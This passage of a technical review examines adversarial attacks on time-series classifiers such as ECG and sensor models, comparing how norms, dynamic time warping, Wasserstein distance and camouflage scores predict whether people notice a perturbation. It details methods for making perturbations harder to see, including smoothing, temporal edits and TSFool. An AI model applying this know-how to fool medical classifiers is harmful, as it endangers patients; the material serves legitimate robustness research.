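Norms can be modified to take order into account. Villmann and Lange describe the Sobolev norm, which also includes the curve's slopes. If we use the differences between neighbouring samples as slopes, the perturbation with one jump has a size of 1.0 and the shuffled version, whose values alternate in sign, has a size of 2.2. Lee and Verleysen (2005), in *Generalisation of the LP norm for time series*, proposed a different measure, based on the areas between the curve and the zero line. Those areas shrink wherever neighbouring values have opposite signs, so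 this measure makes the shuffled version about half the size of the one with one jump. Minimising it would push an attacker towards jagged perturbations, so a measure has to penalise the right orderings as well as take order into account.

Marron and Tsybakov (1995), in *Visual Error Criteria for Qualitative Smoothing*, argue that L1, L2 and L∞ measure only the vertical gaps between an estimated curve and the true one, while people also use horizontal distance when they compare curves by eye. In their example, the true curve has a narrow bump on the right. One estimate leaves the bump out, and another includes it slightly out of place. The estimate with no bump has a smaller error under the usual norms, because a displaced bump counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. In their own visual judgement, Marron and Tsybakov think the displaced bump looks closer to the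 truth, but they accept that this would be wrong in fields such as spectroscopy, where a peak's exact location matters.

Erasing a small wave from an ECG may likewise produce a perturbation with a smaller norm than moving the wave a few samples to the side, even if a cardiologist needs that wave for the diagnosis.

The vertical gap between two curves also overstates how far apart they look where they are steep. If a perturbation shifts a plotted line up by 5 pixels, the old and new curves are 5 pixels apart where the line is flat. Where the line climbs 10 pixels for every pixel across, the shortest distance between them is only about half a pixel. A change of 0.1 can therefore be hard to see on the steep upstroke of a heartbeat but obvious in the flat stretch before the next one.

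The opposite error occurs if someone delays the whole recording by one sample. If the upstroke rises by a full standard deviation between samples, the delay changes a value there by 1.0, ten times the budget, and yet the plot looks the same. (Dynamic time warping, which aligns two series before comparing them, avoids this particular problem.)

### The same budget on different data

A raw norm means little without the length of the series. An L2 budget of 0.98 allows a change of 0.1 at each of 96 steps, but only about 0.01 at each of the 9,000 samples in a 30-second ECG. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows a total L2 size of 0.49 in a 24-step series and 9.5 in the same ECG.

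Comparing the raw values of different measures can also mislead. Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, shows two similar-looking curves with an L1 distance of 24.0, an L2 distance of 2.45 and a Wasserstein distance (roughly, the work needed to reshape one curve into the other) of 0.25. He presents the small Wasserstein value as a sign that this measure captures similarity better, but moving every sample of a 96-step series by 0.25 would give the same three numbers. The L1 distance is large because it adds up 96 changes, while the L∞ distance, which is the largest single change, would also be 0.25. Showing that a measure captures similarity better would require testing whether it ranks pairs of curves as people do.

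The visibility of a perturbation within a given budget also depends on the noise already in the signal. A ripple of 0.1 may be lost in a trace that already jitters by 0.2, but a clean trace would not hide it. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, the study from the CERN particle accelerator, therefore bases its budgets on measured sensor noise. Its classifier reads two radiation sensors, and one may vary much more than the other, so a single budget in raw units would distort the quieter sensor disproportionately. The researchers scaled the budget to each sensor's standard deviation. They allowed 0.10 for fluctuations that affect both sensors together and 0.02 for each sensor's own noise, as a cautious upper limit on what the equipment produces in normal use.

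A budget chosen this way is at least related to whether an altered trace is plausible on its own. The exact choice matters a great deal, since the attack failed on 87% of the test windows at half this budget, 79% at the budget itself and 39% at double.

The CERN study also found a problem with z-normalisation. If an attacker raises one normalised value by 0.1, the mean is no longer 0, so no real recording could have produced that series, even though it is well within the norm bound. The researchers tested this by attacking the normalised input directly, with one budget for both sensors and freedom to alter the zeros that pad out short windows. The attack appeared to fail on only 9.5% of windows. When they rebuilt the altered inputs as sensor signals and ran them through the real system, it failed on 76.7%, so most of the apparent successes depended on inputs that the system would never receive.

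This applies only to attackers who alter the signal before normalisation. Someone who can edit the classifier's input directly can ignore it. Chen and colleagues kept their altered ECGs at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that a later normalisation step would not undo the attack. The first perturbation in the table, a constant offset of 0.1, is the hardest to see on a fitted plot, but normalisation would remove it completely.

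Some natural changes are much larger than the usual budgets. For *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), which concerns recordings of spin rate and friction, domain experts helped choose which perturbations to check: random noise, missing points, a change in overall amplitude and the slow linear drift of an ageing sensor. A drift of 0.01 per step moves the last of 96 samples by 0.95. An L∞ budget of 0.1 excludes that drift but allows a sawtooth that no ageing sensor would produce.

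### Why curves show more than images

Norms are not a reliable guide to human perception even for images, where researchers first adopted them. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected people's ratings of adversarial images and concluded that L0, L2 and L∞ do not correlate with human judgement. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

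Changes to a curve seem even harder for an attacker to hide. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by changing one pixel of a photograph and one time step of an ECG200 heartbeat, each by 37.72%. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the heartbeat has an obvious spike, which would be 113 pixels tall on a 300-pixel-high plot if the percentage refers to the plotted range.

Wang and colleagues call this a toy case, and the comparison isn't quite fair. One time step is about 1% of the heartbeat, while one pixel is about 0.002% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a common size for image classifiers. The difference in visibility therefore comes partly from how much of the data changed and partly from drawing it as a line.

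Chen and colleagues drew the same numbers as grey strips and as curves, which separates the two causes. The changes are 5% of the range in both versions, which is about 13 levels on a standard scale of 256 greys, or 15 pixels on a plot 300 pixels high. The data are identical, so the changes must stand out more in the curves because of how they are drawn. However, this is a single figure that readers judge for themselves.

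Older research on charts may explain this. Heer, Kong and Agrawala (2009), in *Sizing the Horizon*, recount that the cartographer Jacques Bertin ranked spatial position as the best way to show any kind of data, and that later experiments gave such rankings firmer support. A line chart shows each value as a position and the difference between neighbouring values as the slope of a line segment. Changing one sample therefore moves a point and tilts the segments on both sides of it.

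An attacker can also exploit the smallest change in pixel value that an image file can record. Carlini and Wagner fooled an image classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change they describe as impossible to detect visually. A heartbeat file has no comparable minimum change, but the screen that displays the heartbeat has one.

### What the display does to a change of 0.1

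To draw a value v on a plot h pixels high, software typically computes

height in pixels = h × (v − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

*M4* (Jugel, Jerzak and colleagues, 2014), a paper on drawing large datasets quickly, gives a formula for converting data values to pixel positions. If a plot is 300 pixels high and covers six standard deviations, each standard deviation takes up 50 pixels, so a change of 0.1 standard deviations moves the line by 5 pixels. If two neighbouring samples each move by that much in opposite directions, the jump between them changes by 10 pixels. At the ε of 0.3 to 0.4 used to test GENADA, the line can move by 15 to 20 pixels.

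The same perturbation moves the line by only one pixel on a strip 60 pixels high, such as one row in a display of many patients. It also moves the line by one pixel on the full-sized plot if a loose electrode produces a spike and the software stretches the axis from six standard deviations to 30 to fit it, so an attacker could benefit from a poor recording.

Heer and colleagues tested the effect of chart height in controlled experiments. Participants saw two charts, judged which of two marked points had the higher value, and estimated the difference. As the charts shrank, participants answered faster but estimated less accurately. The experiments did not test whether participants could spot a suspicious pattern. A viewer might notice that a line has become jagged even when the chart is too small to estimate the size of the jags accurately.

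Width matters just as much for long recordings. The ECGs that Chen and colleagues attacked have 300 samples per second, so a 30-second recording has 9,000. If software draws it 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels covers nine samples. Jugel and colleagues proved that software can draw a plain two-colour line chart exactly from only four samples per column: the first, last, lowest and highest.

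An attacker could therefore move at least five samples in each column, or 5,000 in the whole recording, anywhere between the column's lowest and highest values without changing any pixel. Some samples could move by well over ten times a budget of 0.1 in a column where the heartbeat rises by two standard deviations, while those in a flat column could hardly move at all.

At this width, the teeth of a ±0.1 sawtooth added along the whole recording would merge and thicken the line by about 10 pixels, which a viewer might take for ordinary noise. If a physician zoomed in on one second, each sample would get more than three pixels and the teeth would appear.

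These calculations suggest that a budget would be more useful if it were also reported in pixels. On the 300-pixel plot above, an L∞ bound of 0.02 guarantees that no point on the curve moves by more than one pixel. This describes what a viewer could see, and a computer can check it. The guarantee holds only for that plot size, range and zoom level, so a paper would have to state all three alongside ε.

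### Why researchers keep using norms

Carlini and Wagner wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and left the search for a better one to others. They used L0, L2 and L∞ because most earlier work did, which let them compare their attacks with it directly. That is still a good reason to use these norms. FGSM, iFGSM and PGD remain the standard baselines, as Baronov and colleagues note, and all three are usually run inside an L∞ bound. These comparisons require the same data, scaled in the same way.

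Norms are also quick to compute. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one step of the attack took 0.05 seconds with the L2 norm and 12.28 seconds with a differentiable version of dynamic time warping. An attack needs hundreds of steps for each ECG, and 300 steps would take 15 seconds with the L2 norm and about an hour with time warping. The squared L2 norm has a simple gradient everywhere, which suits gradient-based attacks, and clipping is enough to enforce an L∞ bound. L0 is harder to use because a count has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to search for the best positions to change.

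The strongest reason to keep norms is that they give defenders a simple way to define a set of perturbations, which they can then try to prove never change the label. Such a proof is useful even if the set does not match human perception. If no change of up to 0.1 to a heartbeat alters the classifier's label, then no invisible change within that bound does either. Including visible changes only makes the test stricter than necessary.

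An attacker who cites the same bound as evidence of invisibility has a much weaker argument, because the bound also allows jagged perturbations that are easy to see. The defender's proof also doesn't cover slow drift or a one-sample delay, which can go unnoticed even though they are far outside the bound.

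## Do distances based on shape match human judgement better than norms?

Delaying a heartbeat by one sample can exceed a norm budget tenfold and still leave the curve looking the same. Shape-based distances try to avoid this by matching peaks even if they occur at slightly different times. Chen and colleagues considered using one in their ECG attack because earlier research had found that it ranks curves more like people do. However, that research asked people about plainly different curves, so it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a small perturbation.

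### Dynamic time warping

Chen and colleagues considered the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, which pairs up the points of two series before comparing them. Each point must be paired at least once, and the pairs must stay in time order. A point can be paired with several others, which in effect stretches time there. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference between paired points that any such pairing can give.

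Software finds that pairing by filling in a table. Each cell holds the lowest cost of pairing the first i points of x with the first j points of y:

M(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min( M(i−1, j), M(i, j−1), M(i−1, j−1) )

The series x = [0, 0, 3, 1] and y = [0, 3, 2, 1] both peak at 3, but y peaks one step earlier and then falls more gradually.

| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 3 | y₃ = 2 | y₄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
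| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| x₃ = 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x₄ = 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The DTW distance is the bottom-right value, 1. The pairing with the smallest total difference matches both zeros in x with the single zero in y, the two peaks with each other, and the two final 1s with each other. It also matches the peak in x with the 2 in y, which adds 1 to the distance. Comparing the series step by step gives an L1 distance of 4, mostly because the peaks don't line up.

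The Fréchet distance also uses the best pairing, but it is the largest difference in any pair instead of the total. If a dog and its owner walk along two separate paths without turning back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish. In the example above, the Fréchet distance is 1, while the largest step-by-step difference (the L∞ distance) is 3.

### How people rank similar curves

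*Evaluating Subjective Accuracy in Time Series Pattern-Matching Using Human-Annotated Rankings* (Eichmann and Zgraggen, 2015) tested whether such distances agree with human judgement. Six graduate students with no experience of time-series analysis drew 112 patterns they wanted to find in four datasets, such as Microsoft's share price and Michael Jordan's points per game. The researchers chose eight of the drawings and took 100 candidate stretches of data for each.

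Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored each candidate's similarity to the drawing from 1 to 10. Eichmann and Zgraggen kept the 15 best candidates for each drawing and showed them in pairs. For every pair, nine workers chose the curve that looked more like the drawing, and their votes produced a ranking.

DTW came closest to the human rankings, while Euclidean distance (the L2 norm of the difference) did worse or equally well. In one example, the rank correlation with the human ranking (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.9 for DTW and 0.775 for Euclidean distance. With 15 curves, these values mean that DTW typically put a curve about two places from its human rank, and Euclidean distance about three.

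Eichmann and Zgraggen call their evidence anecdotal and say that a rigorous statistical analysis is still needed. The task also suited DTW, since people drawing a pattern by hand will probably put its features at slightly wrong times. Converting the pen strokes to evenly spaced values also distorted some short drawings, which hurt Euclidean distance more than DTW.

The larger problem for research on invisibility is that both candidates visibly differed from the drawing, and the workers only had to decide which one differed less. A distance could rank such curves perfectly and still fail to predict how large a change must be before people notice it.

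The result may also depend on the type of chart. Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Similarity Perception in Time Series Visualizations*, ran two laboratory experiments with brain recordings from a patient at an epilepsy clinic. Participants saw a pattern and chose the most similar of four candidates. The researchers compared line charts, colorfields and horizon graphs. Line charts show values by height, and colorfields show them by colour. Horizon graphs cut a line chart into coloured bands and overlay them to save space.

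The patterns came from places where neuroscientists had marked possible signs of epilepsy, and the researchers picked cases where the competing distances gave clearly different results.

The first experiment compared Euclidean distance with DTW. People's choices agreed with DTW more when they used horizon graphs than when they used line charts or colorfields. The second compared distances with and without z-normalisation. With line charts and colorfields, people seemed to ignore differences in vertical position and scale, which z-normalisation removes, but with horizon graphs they did not. Horizon graphs favoured DTW most, but cardiologists read ECGs as line charts.

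Gogolou and colleagues also review an experiment by Correll and Gleicher, who distorted simple patterns in controlled ways. Most of the distortions did not make the patterns look less similar, and no single algorithm matched people's judgements.

Another option is to fit a distance directly to human judgements. Experts often disagree when they label medical recordings, but they tend to be more consistent when they compare pairs of series. *Ranking Time Series using a Time Warping Ideal Point Model* (2026) therefore uses pairwise comparisons to build a ranking model based on DTW and a similar distance. Researchers could collect judgements about original and altered heartbeats in the same way.

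Audio researchers have a measure based on human hearing. A loud sound can hide a quieter one at a nearby frequency, and listening experiments have established roughly how quiet the second sound must be, a level called the masking threshold. In 2019, Qin and colleagues used this threshold to attack a speech recogniser. They calculated it for each short stretch of a recording and penalised the perturbation wherever it exceeded it. The attack made the recogniser transcribe whole sentences of their choice, with a 100% success rate.

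A similar threshold for line charts would be the smallest ripple that people notice on a given curve. It would probably depend on the plot's size and the original line's roughness. Gogolou and colleagues' results suggest that researchers would have to measure it separately for each type of display.

### Using DTW in an attack

A gradient-based attack needs to know how the distance responds to a small change in each sample. DTW makes this difficult because a tiny change can switch the cheapest pairing, which makes the slope jump. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum in the formula with a smooth version:

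softmin(a, b, c) = −γ log( e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ) + e^(−c/γ) )

The constant γ sets the amount of smoothing. In the table above, the cell that pairs the two peaks has neighbours with costs of 3, 3 and 0. The ordinary minimum is 0, while the soft minimum with γ = 1 is about −0.1, because the more expensive pairings still have a little influence. (Soft-DTW can therefore be negative, which an ordinary distance can't.)

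Soft-DTW smooths DTW but still fills a table of the same size, with 9,216 cells for two 96-sample heartbeats and 81 million for two 9,000-sample ECGs. This is why Chen and colleagues' attack ran so slowly with soft-DTW. A graphics processor would not help much, because each cell can be computed only after some of its neighbours. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced DTW with a measure of smoothness that was as fast to compute as the L2 norm.

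In 2022, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa avoided this computation with an attack that picks a pairing at random and measures the distance along that pairing alone. DTW uses the pairing with the smallest distance, so the true DTW distance can't be larger than this value, and keeping the value small keeps the DTW distance small too. A pairing of two 9,000-sample ECGs has at most 17,999 pairs, while the full table has 81 million cells. Different random pairings also lead to different adversarial examples.

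According to Wang and colleagues, Belkhouja and colleagues argue that a norm bound can allow changes that turn a series into a genuine example of another class. Training a classifier to ignore such changes would teach it to mislabel those series. This is a good argument against using a norm to judge whether a series has kept its meaning, but DTW has a similar problem. Some heart-rhythm disorders show up as uneven gaps between beats. If an attacker lengthens a flat gap by repeating the same value, the DTW distance is zero, even though the change may alter the diagnosis.

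It helps that most software for dynamic time warping (DTW) limits how far apart in time two matched points can be. With a limit of zero, DTW becomes an ordinary step-by-step distance. The right limit therefore depends on how much a delay matters for the diagnosis, which can't be determined from what viewers can see.

DTW handles timing better than a norm does, but it can also give a jagged change the same distance as a smooth one. Suppose a series is flat at zero for 96 steps. Raising every sample by 0.1 gives a DTW distance of 9.6, because each altered sample has to pair with a zero. Alternately raising and lowering the samples by 0.1 also gives 9.6.

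### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it would take to turn one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Wessell applies it to two series u and v by comparing their running sums:

W(u, v) = |u₁ − v₁| + |(u₁ + u₂) − (v₁ + v₂)| + … + |(u₁ + … + uₙ) − (v₁ + … + vₙ)|

The comparison with earth is loose, because two piles must contain the same amount, while the values in two heartbeats can add up to different totals. Wessell acknowledges this and uses the distance because it has worked well elsewhere in machine learning. The distance is also easy to differentiate.

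The formula gives very different values for perturbations with the same L1 norm. The table shows three ways of changing every sample of a 96-sample heartbeat by 0.1.

| Perturbation | L1 | Wasserstein, from running sums |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample raised | 9.6 | 465.6 |
| First half raised, second half lowered | 9.6 | 230.4 |
| Samples raised and lowered in turn | 9.6 | 4.8 |

The sawtooth scores lowest because each downward change cancels the upward change before it, so the running sums stay close. A constant offset, which is invisible on a plot whose axes are fitted to the curve, scores almost 100 times higher. An attacker who minimises this distance will therefore tend to produce jagged perturbations.

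Wessell gives an example of two similar-looking curves with an L1 distance of 24.0 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.25, but this formula cannot produce those values. Each change in the series is the difference between two neighbouring running sums, so under this formula the Wasserstein distance must be at least half the L1 distance, which is 12 here. The 0.25 must come from a different scaling or version of the distance.

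Wessell also built attacks around several distances and measured the perturbations in other ways. The choice of measure largely determined which attack looked most subtle. On ECG200, he compared attacks that had success rates of about 89% to 95% against four neural networks. The L∞ attack produced the smallest average Fréchet distance on all four, which makes sense because both measures record a largest gap. The Wasserstein attack produced the smallest Wasserstein distance but the largest Fréchet distance on every network, and its average DTW distance was between 1.1 and 2.8 times that of the L2 attack.

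Some attacks minimised a mixture of the L2 and Wasserstein distances. On two networks, the best mixtures produced smaller L2 distances than the attack designed to minimise L2 alone. This should not happen if each search finds its minimum, so the searches probably stopped too early, after only 50 steps. Wessell also asked medical professionals to judge the altered heartbeats, but found no statistically significant difference between the distances.

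### Bounds on statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa proposed another alternative to norms in 2022. Their attack limits how much it can change summary statistics of the series, such as its mean and variance. For each statistic S, the attacker must satisfy

|S(x + δ) − S(x)| ≤ ε_S

where ε_S is a separate limit for that statistic. Instead of simply adding a perturbation, the attack applies a polynomial transformation to the series and adjusts its coefficients until the classifier gives the wrong label. Belkhouja and Doppa also derived limits within which a classifier's label provably stays the same.

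Such bounds suit programs that check the statistics of incoming data. They are a poorer guide to what people see, because the mean and variance, like norms, don't depend on the order of the values. A ±0.1 sawtooth leaves the mean of a z-normalised heartbeat at 0 and raises its variance only from 1 to about 1.01. A constant offset of 0.5 breaks any tight limit on the mean, although the plotted curve can look identical.

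If the software z-normalises the altered series again, the mean and variance return to 0 and 1 whatever the attacker did, so limits on those two statistics do not rule out any perturbation. Statistics that depend on the order of the values, such as the correlation between neighbouring values, would be more useful.

### Editing time steps instead of values

Another way to preserve a shape is to leave most of the values alone and change when they occur. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, did this with handwriting recorded as a sequence of pen positions. Norm-bounded attacks make such strokes visibly shaky. Their attack instead repeats two edits:

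1. Delete the pen position that most supports the correct label, according to a method that estimates each time step's influence on the classifier.
2. Insert a new position halfway between two neighbours where that support is weakest.

The attack preserves the sequence's length and never deletes an endpoint. It stops when the label changes or after a maximum number of rounds. For some characters, one deletion and one insertion were enough to change the label.

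Tamura and colleagues made the edits using one convolutional network, then tested them on other classifiers with a single attempt and no feedback. On handwritten digits, the edits reduced a transformer's accuracy from 98.2% to 68.8%, while the best of seven attacks that add a perturbation reduced it to 83.3%. On Chinese characters, the edits reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 47.9%, while none of the seven attacks brought it below 90.4%.

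The Carlini-Wagner attack did much better against the network it was designed for. It reduced that network's accuracy on the digits to 0.69%, while the time edits reduced it to 25.5%.

Tamura and colleagues measured visibility by drawing the original and altered characters as small images and comparing them with SSIM, an image-similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The time edits scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on digits and Latin letters. Deleting a point at a sharp corner cuts the corner off, which can change the drawn shape, and the deletions tended to cluster. Choosing the edits by gradient spread them out and raised the score to about 0.85, but the attack then fooled the classifiers less often. The researchers left testing the images on people to future work.

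The edits are also easier to hide in handwriting than in most time series, because a finished letter does not show how fast the pen moved. Suppose the pen moves 2 millimetres per time step along a straight line. Deleting one position makes the pen cover 4 millimetres in one step, and inserting a midpoint creates two steps of 1 millimetre. The line looks the same, but a plot of pen speed would show a spike at the deletion and a dip at the insertion.

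Deleting one sample from a recorded heartbeat and inserting another elsewhere would shift everything between them by one sample. A norm would add the resulting difference at every shifted step, while DTW would add distance only for the deleted or inserted points. A viewer would probably not notice one such shift, but many in the same direction would visibly move a wave.

### Closeness to a class

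All of these distances compare the altered series with the original, which few viewers would have. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether the altered series still looks like a member of its true class. Their camouflage coefficient is

C = (distance from the true class's average / typical distance in that class) ÷ (distance from the wrong class's average / typical distance in that class)

The "wrong class" is the one the classifier predicts. Wang and colleagues compute a class's average by averaging all its test series at each time step. The typical distance is the mean distance between that average and the members of the class. A coefficient below 1 means that the altered series is relatively closer to its true class, and lower values mean better camouflage. They consider an attack with a coefficient above 1 a partial failure, because the classifier's mistake is then no longer surprising.

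Suppose a normal heartbeat is altered so that the classifier calls it abnormal. The altered heartbeat lies 6 units from the normal average and 7.5 from the abnormal average. If members of both classes typically lie 5 units from their own average, the relative distances are 1.2 and 1.5, and their ratio, the coefficient, is 0.8. But if abnormal heartbeats vary more and typically lie 7.5 units from the abnormal average, the second relative distance is 1.0 and the coefficient rises to 1.2. The altered heartbeat is then more typical of the abnormal class, even though it is still nearer to the normal average.

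TSFool, their attack on recurrent networks, looks for low coefficients by starting from mistakes that the network already makes:

1. Build a simpler model that imitates the network. It divides the input values into small intervals, groups the network's outputs at each time step into a limited set of states, and counts how often each interval leads from one state to another.
2. Find test series that the simpler model classifies correctly and the network gets wrong. Wang and colleagues expect these to look like ordinary members of their class.
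3. For each of these series, find the nearest series of the same class that the network gets right.
4. Blend the two, and narrow down the point at which the network's label changes. If it changes between 30% and 40% of the way across, the next round searches only that range.
5. Take the blend just before the change and add a very small amount of noise in the same direction, leaving out randomly chosen time steps. Repeat this to make a batch of adversarial examples.

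The result is mostly a mixture of two real series with the same correct label, which is a sensible way to preserve that label. The method works only if the network already misclassifies suitable series. The LSTM in the ECG200 experiment misclassified 26 of the 100 test heartbeats, so there were many to choose from.

### What TSFool achieved

Wang and colleagues tested TSFool on ten univariate datasets and one with two channels. The table gives averages for the univariate datasets. "Relative size" is the size of the perturbation compared with the range of values in the data. Boundary Attack is a black-box method that searches along the border between two labels.

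| Attack | Success rate | Relative size | Camouflage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.1% | 37.1% | 1.08 |
| PGD | 76.8% | 22.7% | 0.99 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 69.9% | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.0% | 3.0% | 0.88 |
| TSFool | 87.8% | 4.6% | 0.81 |

TSFool took 0.02 seconds per example, compared with 9 seconds for Boundary Attack. On ECG200, the average DTW distance from the original was 0.64 for TSFool and 1.17 for PGD. On the two-channel dataset, all 20 of TSFool's examples succeeded, with a coefficient of 0.60.

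TSFool's lead on the camouflage coefficient depends on how Wang and colleagues averaged the results. They left out each attack's highest and lowest results, which removed a coefficient of 1.60 for TSFool on one dataset. Across all ten datasets, TSFool averages 0.875 and Boundary Attack 0.865. TSFool still had the lowest coefficient on six datasets, but its coefficient was above 1 on two.

The success rates are not directly comparable either. On ECG200, TSFool succeeded 94% of the time and HopSkipJump, a refinement of Boundary Attack, 74%. But 74% is also the network's accuracy on unaltered heartbeats, and the same match appears on three other two-class datasets. The two percentages would match if HopSkipJump flipped every label, because the heartbeats the network originally got wrong would then be classified correctly. TSFool starts only from series the network gets right, so its maximum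 is 100%. When Wang and colleagues gave the other attacks the same starting series, the best of them succeeded 84% of the time, much closer to TSFool's 88%.

### Does the coefficient measure camouflage?

A class average can look unlike any member of the class. Suppose a class contains [0, 4, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 4, 0], which have the same peak at different times. Their average is [0, 2, 2, 0], a plateau half as high. An altered series with exactly that shape would have a coefficient of 0, the best possible score, but a viewer who knew the class would find it odd. The problem should be smaller for ECG200, where the heartbeats are aligned, than for recordings that start at arbitrary times.

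The coefficient also still uses a norm to measure distance, so jagged noise barely changes it. If we add a ±0.1 sawtooth to the heartbeat in the first example, its distances to the two averages grow from 6 to about 6.08 and from 7.5 to about 7.56. The coefficient rises only from 0.800 to 0.804, although the sawtooth could be obvious on a plot.

The coefficient's formula does not include the original series. If an attacker replaced one patient's normal heartbeat with another patient's, the coefficient could be excellent even though the two curves were easy to tell apart. It is therefore closer to a test of whether a series is plausible on its own, or keeps its correct label, than of whether it is indistinguishable from the original when the two are compared side by side. In Wang and colleagues' tests, volunteers likewise judged how well a series fitted a group.

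Measuring the distance to the nearest genuine members of each class, instead of to an average, would avoid the plateau problem. Using DTW for that distance would also tolerate small differences in timing. But neither change would penalise a sawtooth on a flat stretch of the curve, so an attacker would still need a separate limit on roughness.

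## Do smooth perturbations hide better than rapid ones?

To hide a perturbation in a plotted curve, most researchers suppress its rapid changes, so that it bends slowly along the curve. An attack from 2025 instead removes the slow changes and keeps the rapid ones. Researchers on each side say that their own perturbations are harder to see.

### How sign steps leave square waves and sawteeth

The dispute begins with a side effect of FGSM, BIM and PGD. These attacks follow only the sign of the gradient, so they push many samples to the ε limit. If the sign stays the same for 20 samples in a row, the attack shifts all 20 by the same amount. When the sign flips, the perturbation jumps to the opposite limit. This produces a square wave, or a sawtooth if the sign flips at every sample.

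The square steps in the ECGs that Han and colleagues attacked with PGD are one example. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, prove part of the reason for them. They compare the sign step with the fast gradient method (FGM), which keeps the relative sizes of the slopes:

FGM: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

sign step of the same L2 size: δ = ε · sign(g) / √T

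Here g is the list of slopes and T is the length of the series. Suppose the slopes at four neighbouring samples are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the L2 budget is 0.2. The sign step raises each sample by 0.1, for a total of 0.4. FGM raises the first by 0.17 and the others by 0.06, for a total of 0.35. When all the slopes have the same sign, the sign step shifts the average level as much as any perturbation of that L2 size can.

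The proof doesn't cover slopes of mixed sign. If two neighbouring slopes are 3 and −1, the changes in the sign step cancel out, while FGM still leaves an upward shift. So the proof explains the plateaus but not the sawteeth.

Researchers also describe these artefacts in opposite terms. Gu and colleagues call them low-frequency, or slow, while Baronov and colleagues call the artefacts of FGSM and iFGSM high-frequency. A square wave fits both descriptions, because its plateaus are slow and its edges are rapid. The two descriptions suggest different fixes: smoothing the perturbation if the edges are to blame, or removing its slow part if the plateaus are.

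### Smoothing with Gaussian kernels

Han and colleagues smooth the perturbation by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, called a Gaussian kernel. A neighbour m samples away gets a weight proportional to exp(−m²/2σ²), so a larger σ spreads the average more evenly. Their altered ECG is

x + (1/5) · [ θ ⊛ K(5, 1) + θ ⊛ K(7, 3) + θ ⊛ K(11, 5) + θ ⊛ K(15, 7) + θ ⊛ K(19, 10) ]

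where θ is the unsmoothed perturbation, ⊛ stands for convolution, and K(s, σ) is a kernel that covers s samples. The recordings have 300 samples per second, so the widest kernel covers about 63 milliseconds.

Direct calculation shows that these kernels shrink an alternating sawtooth of ±0.1 to about ±0.004. They reduce a one-sample spike to about 17% of its height and spread it over 19 samples. But a sine wave with a 96-sample period keeps about 98% of its height.

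Han and colleagues smooth the perturbation during the search, since smoothing it after PGD might remove the changes that fooled the classifier. They run 20 steps of ordinary PGD, then 40 more in which the gradient measures how changing θ affects the loss after smoothing. At each step they clip θ to the budget. The weights in each kernel sum to 1, so the smoothed perturbation stays within the budget too.

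Han and colleagues' smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs that the network had classified correctly, and clinicians found its altered ECGs harder to pick out than PGD's. The paper gives no success rate for PGD without smoothing, so it is unclear how much the smoothing lowered it.

The smooth perturbations did not need exact values to fool the network. Han and colleagues added random noise to their adversarial examples and smoothed the perturbations again. This still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the ECGs they had attacked successfully. For one ECG they repeated the process 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every version.

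Other ECG researchers have adopted the method. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) uses the same five kernels on the same dataset to test a defence. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) also uses Gaussian smoothing, but argues that changing a raw ECG often produces a physiologically implausible waveform. It therefore perturbs a compressed representation of the ECG, and a second network rebuilds the signal from it.

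In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) also favour slow perturbations, because they expect clinicians to dismiss rapid noise as non-biological "jitter". *CPR* (2025), from the same group, cites Han and colleagues for the claim that rapid noise is easy to detect. The recent papers favouring slow perturbations therefore rely largely on the 2019 study.

### Penalties for roughness

Chen and colleagues do not filter the perturbation. They add up how rough it is and search for the least rough perturbation that produces the chosen label. Their smoothness score is

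d(δ) = variance of the steps δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂, …, δₙ − δₙ₋₁

A lower score means a smoother perturbation. The score is the variance of the steps in δ, so it is zero whenever the steps are all equal, as they are in a constant δ or any straight ramp. The slow sensor drift of 0.01 per step scores zero, even though an L∞ budget of 0.1 would exclude it. Chen and colleagues overlook ramps when they write that a score of zero means that δ is constant and the altered ECG has exactly the same shape as the original.

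The ramp might go unnoticed anyway, since ECG recordings often drift slowly, but the score does not limit how far the ramp can tilt the curve. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that does, by adding 0.01 times the squared L2 norm. With this term, the ramp scores 0.29, while a ±0.1 sawtooth scores about 0.05.

In tests on four heart-rhythm classes, smoothing the perturbation did not reduce the attack's success rate. The L2 attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, depending on the original and target classes. The smoothness attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time for every pair of classes, and the combined version always succeeded.

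These attacks have no cap on the perturbation, though, so if a smooth perturbation needs to be larger to work, the search can make it larger. Any disadvantage of smoothness would then appear in the size of the changes, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

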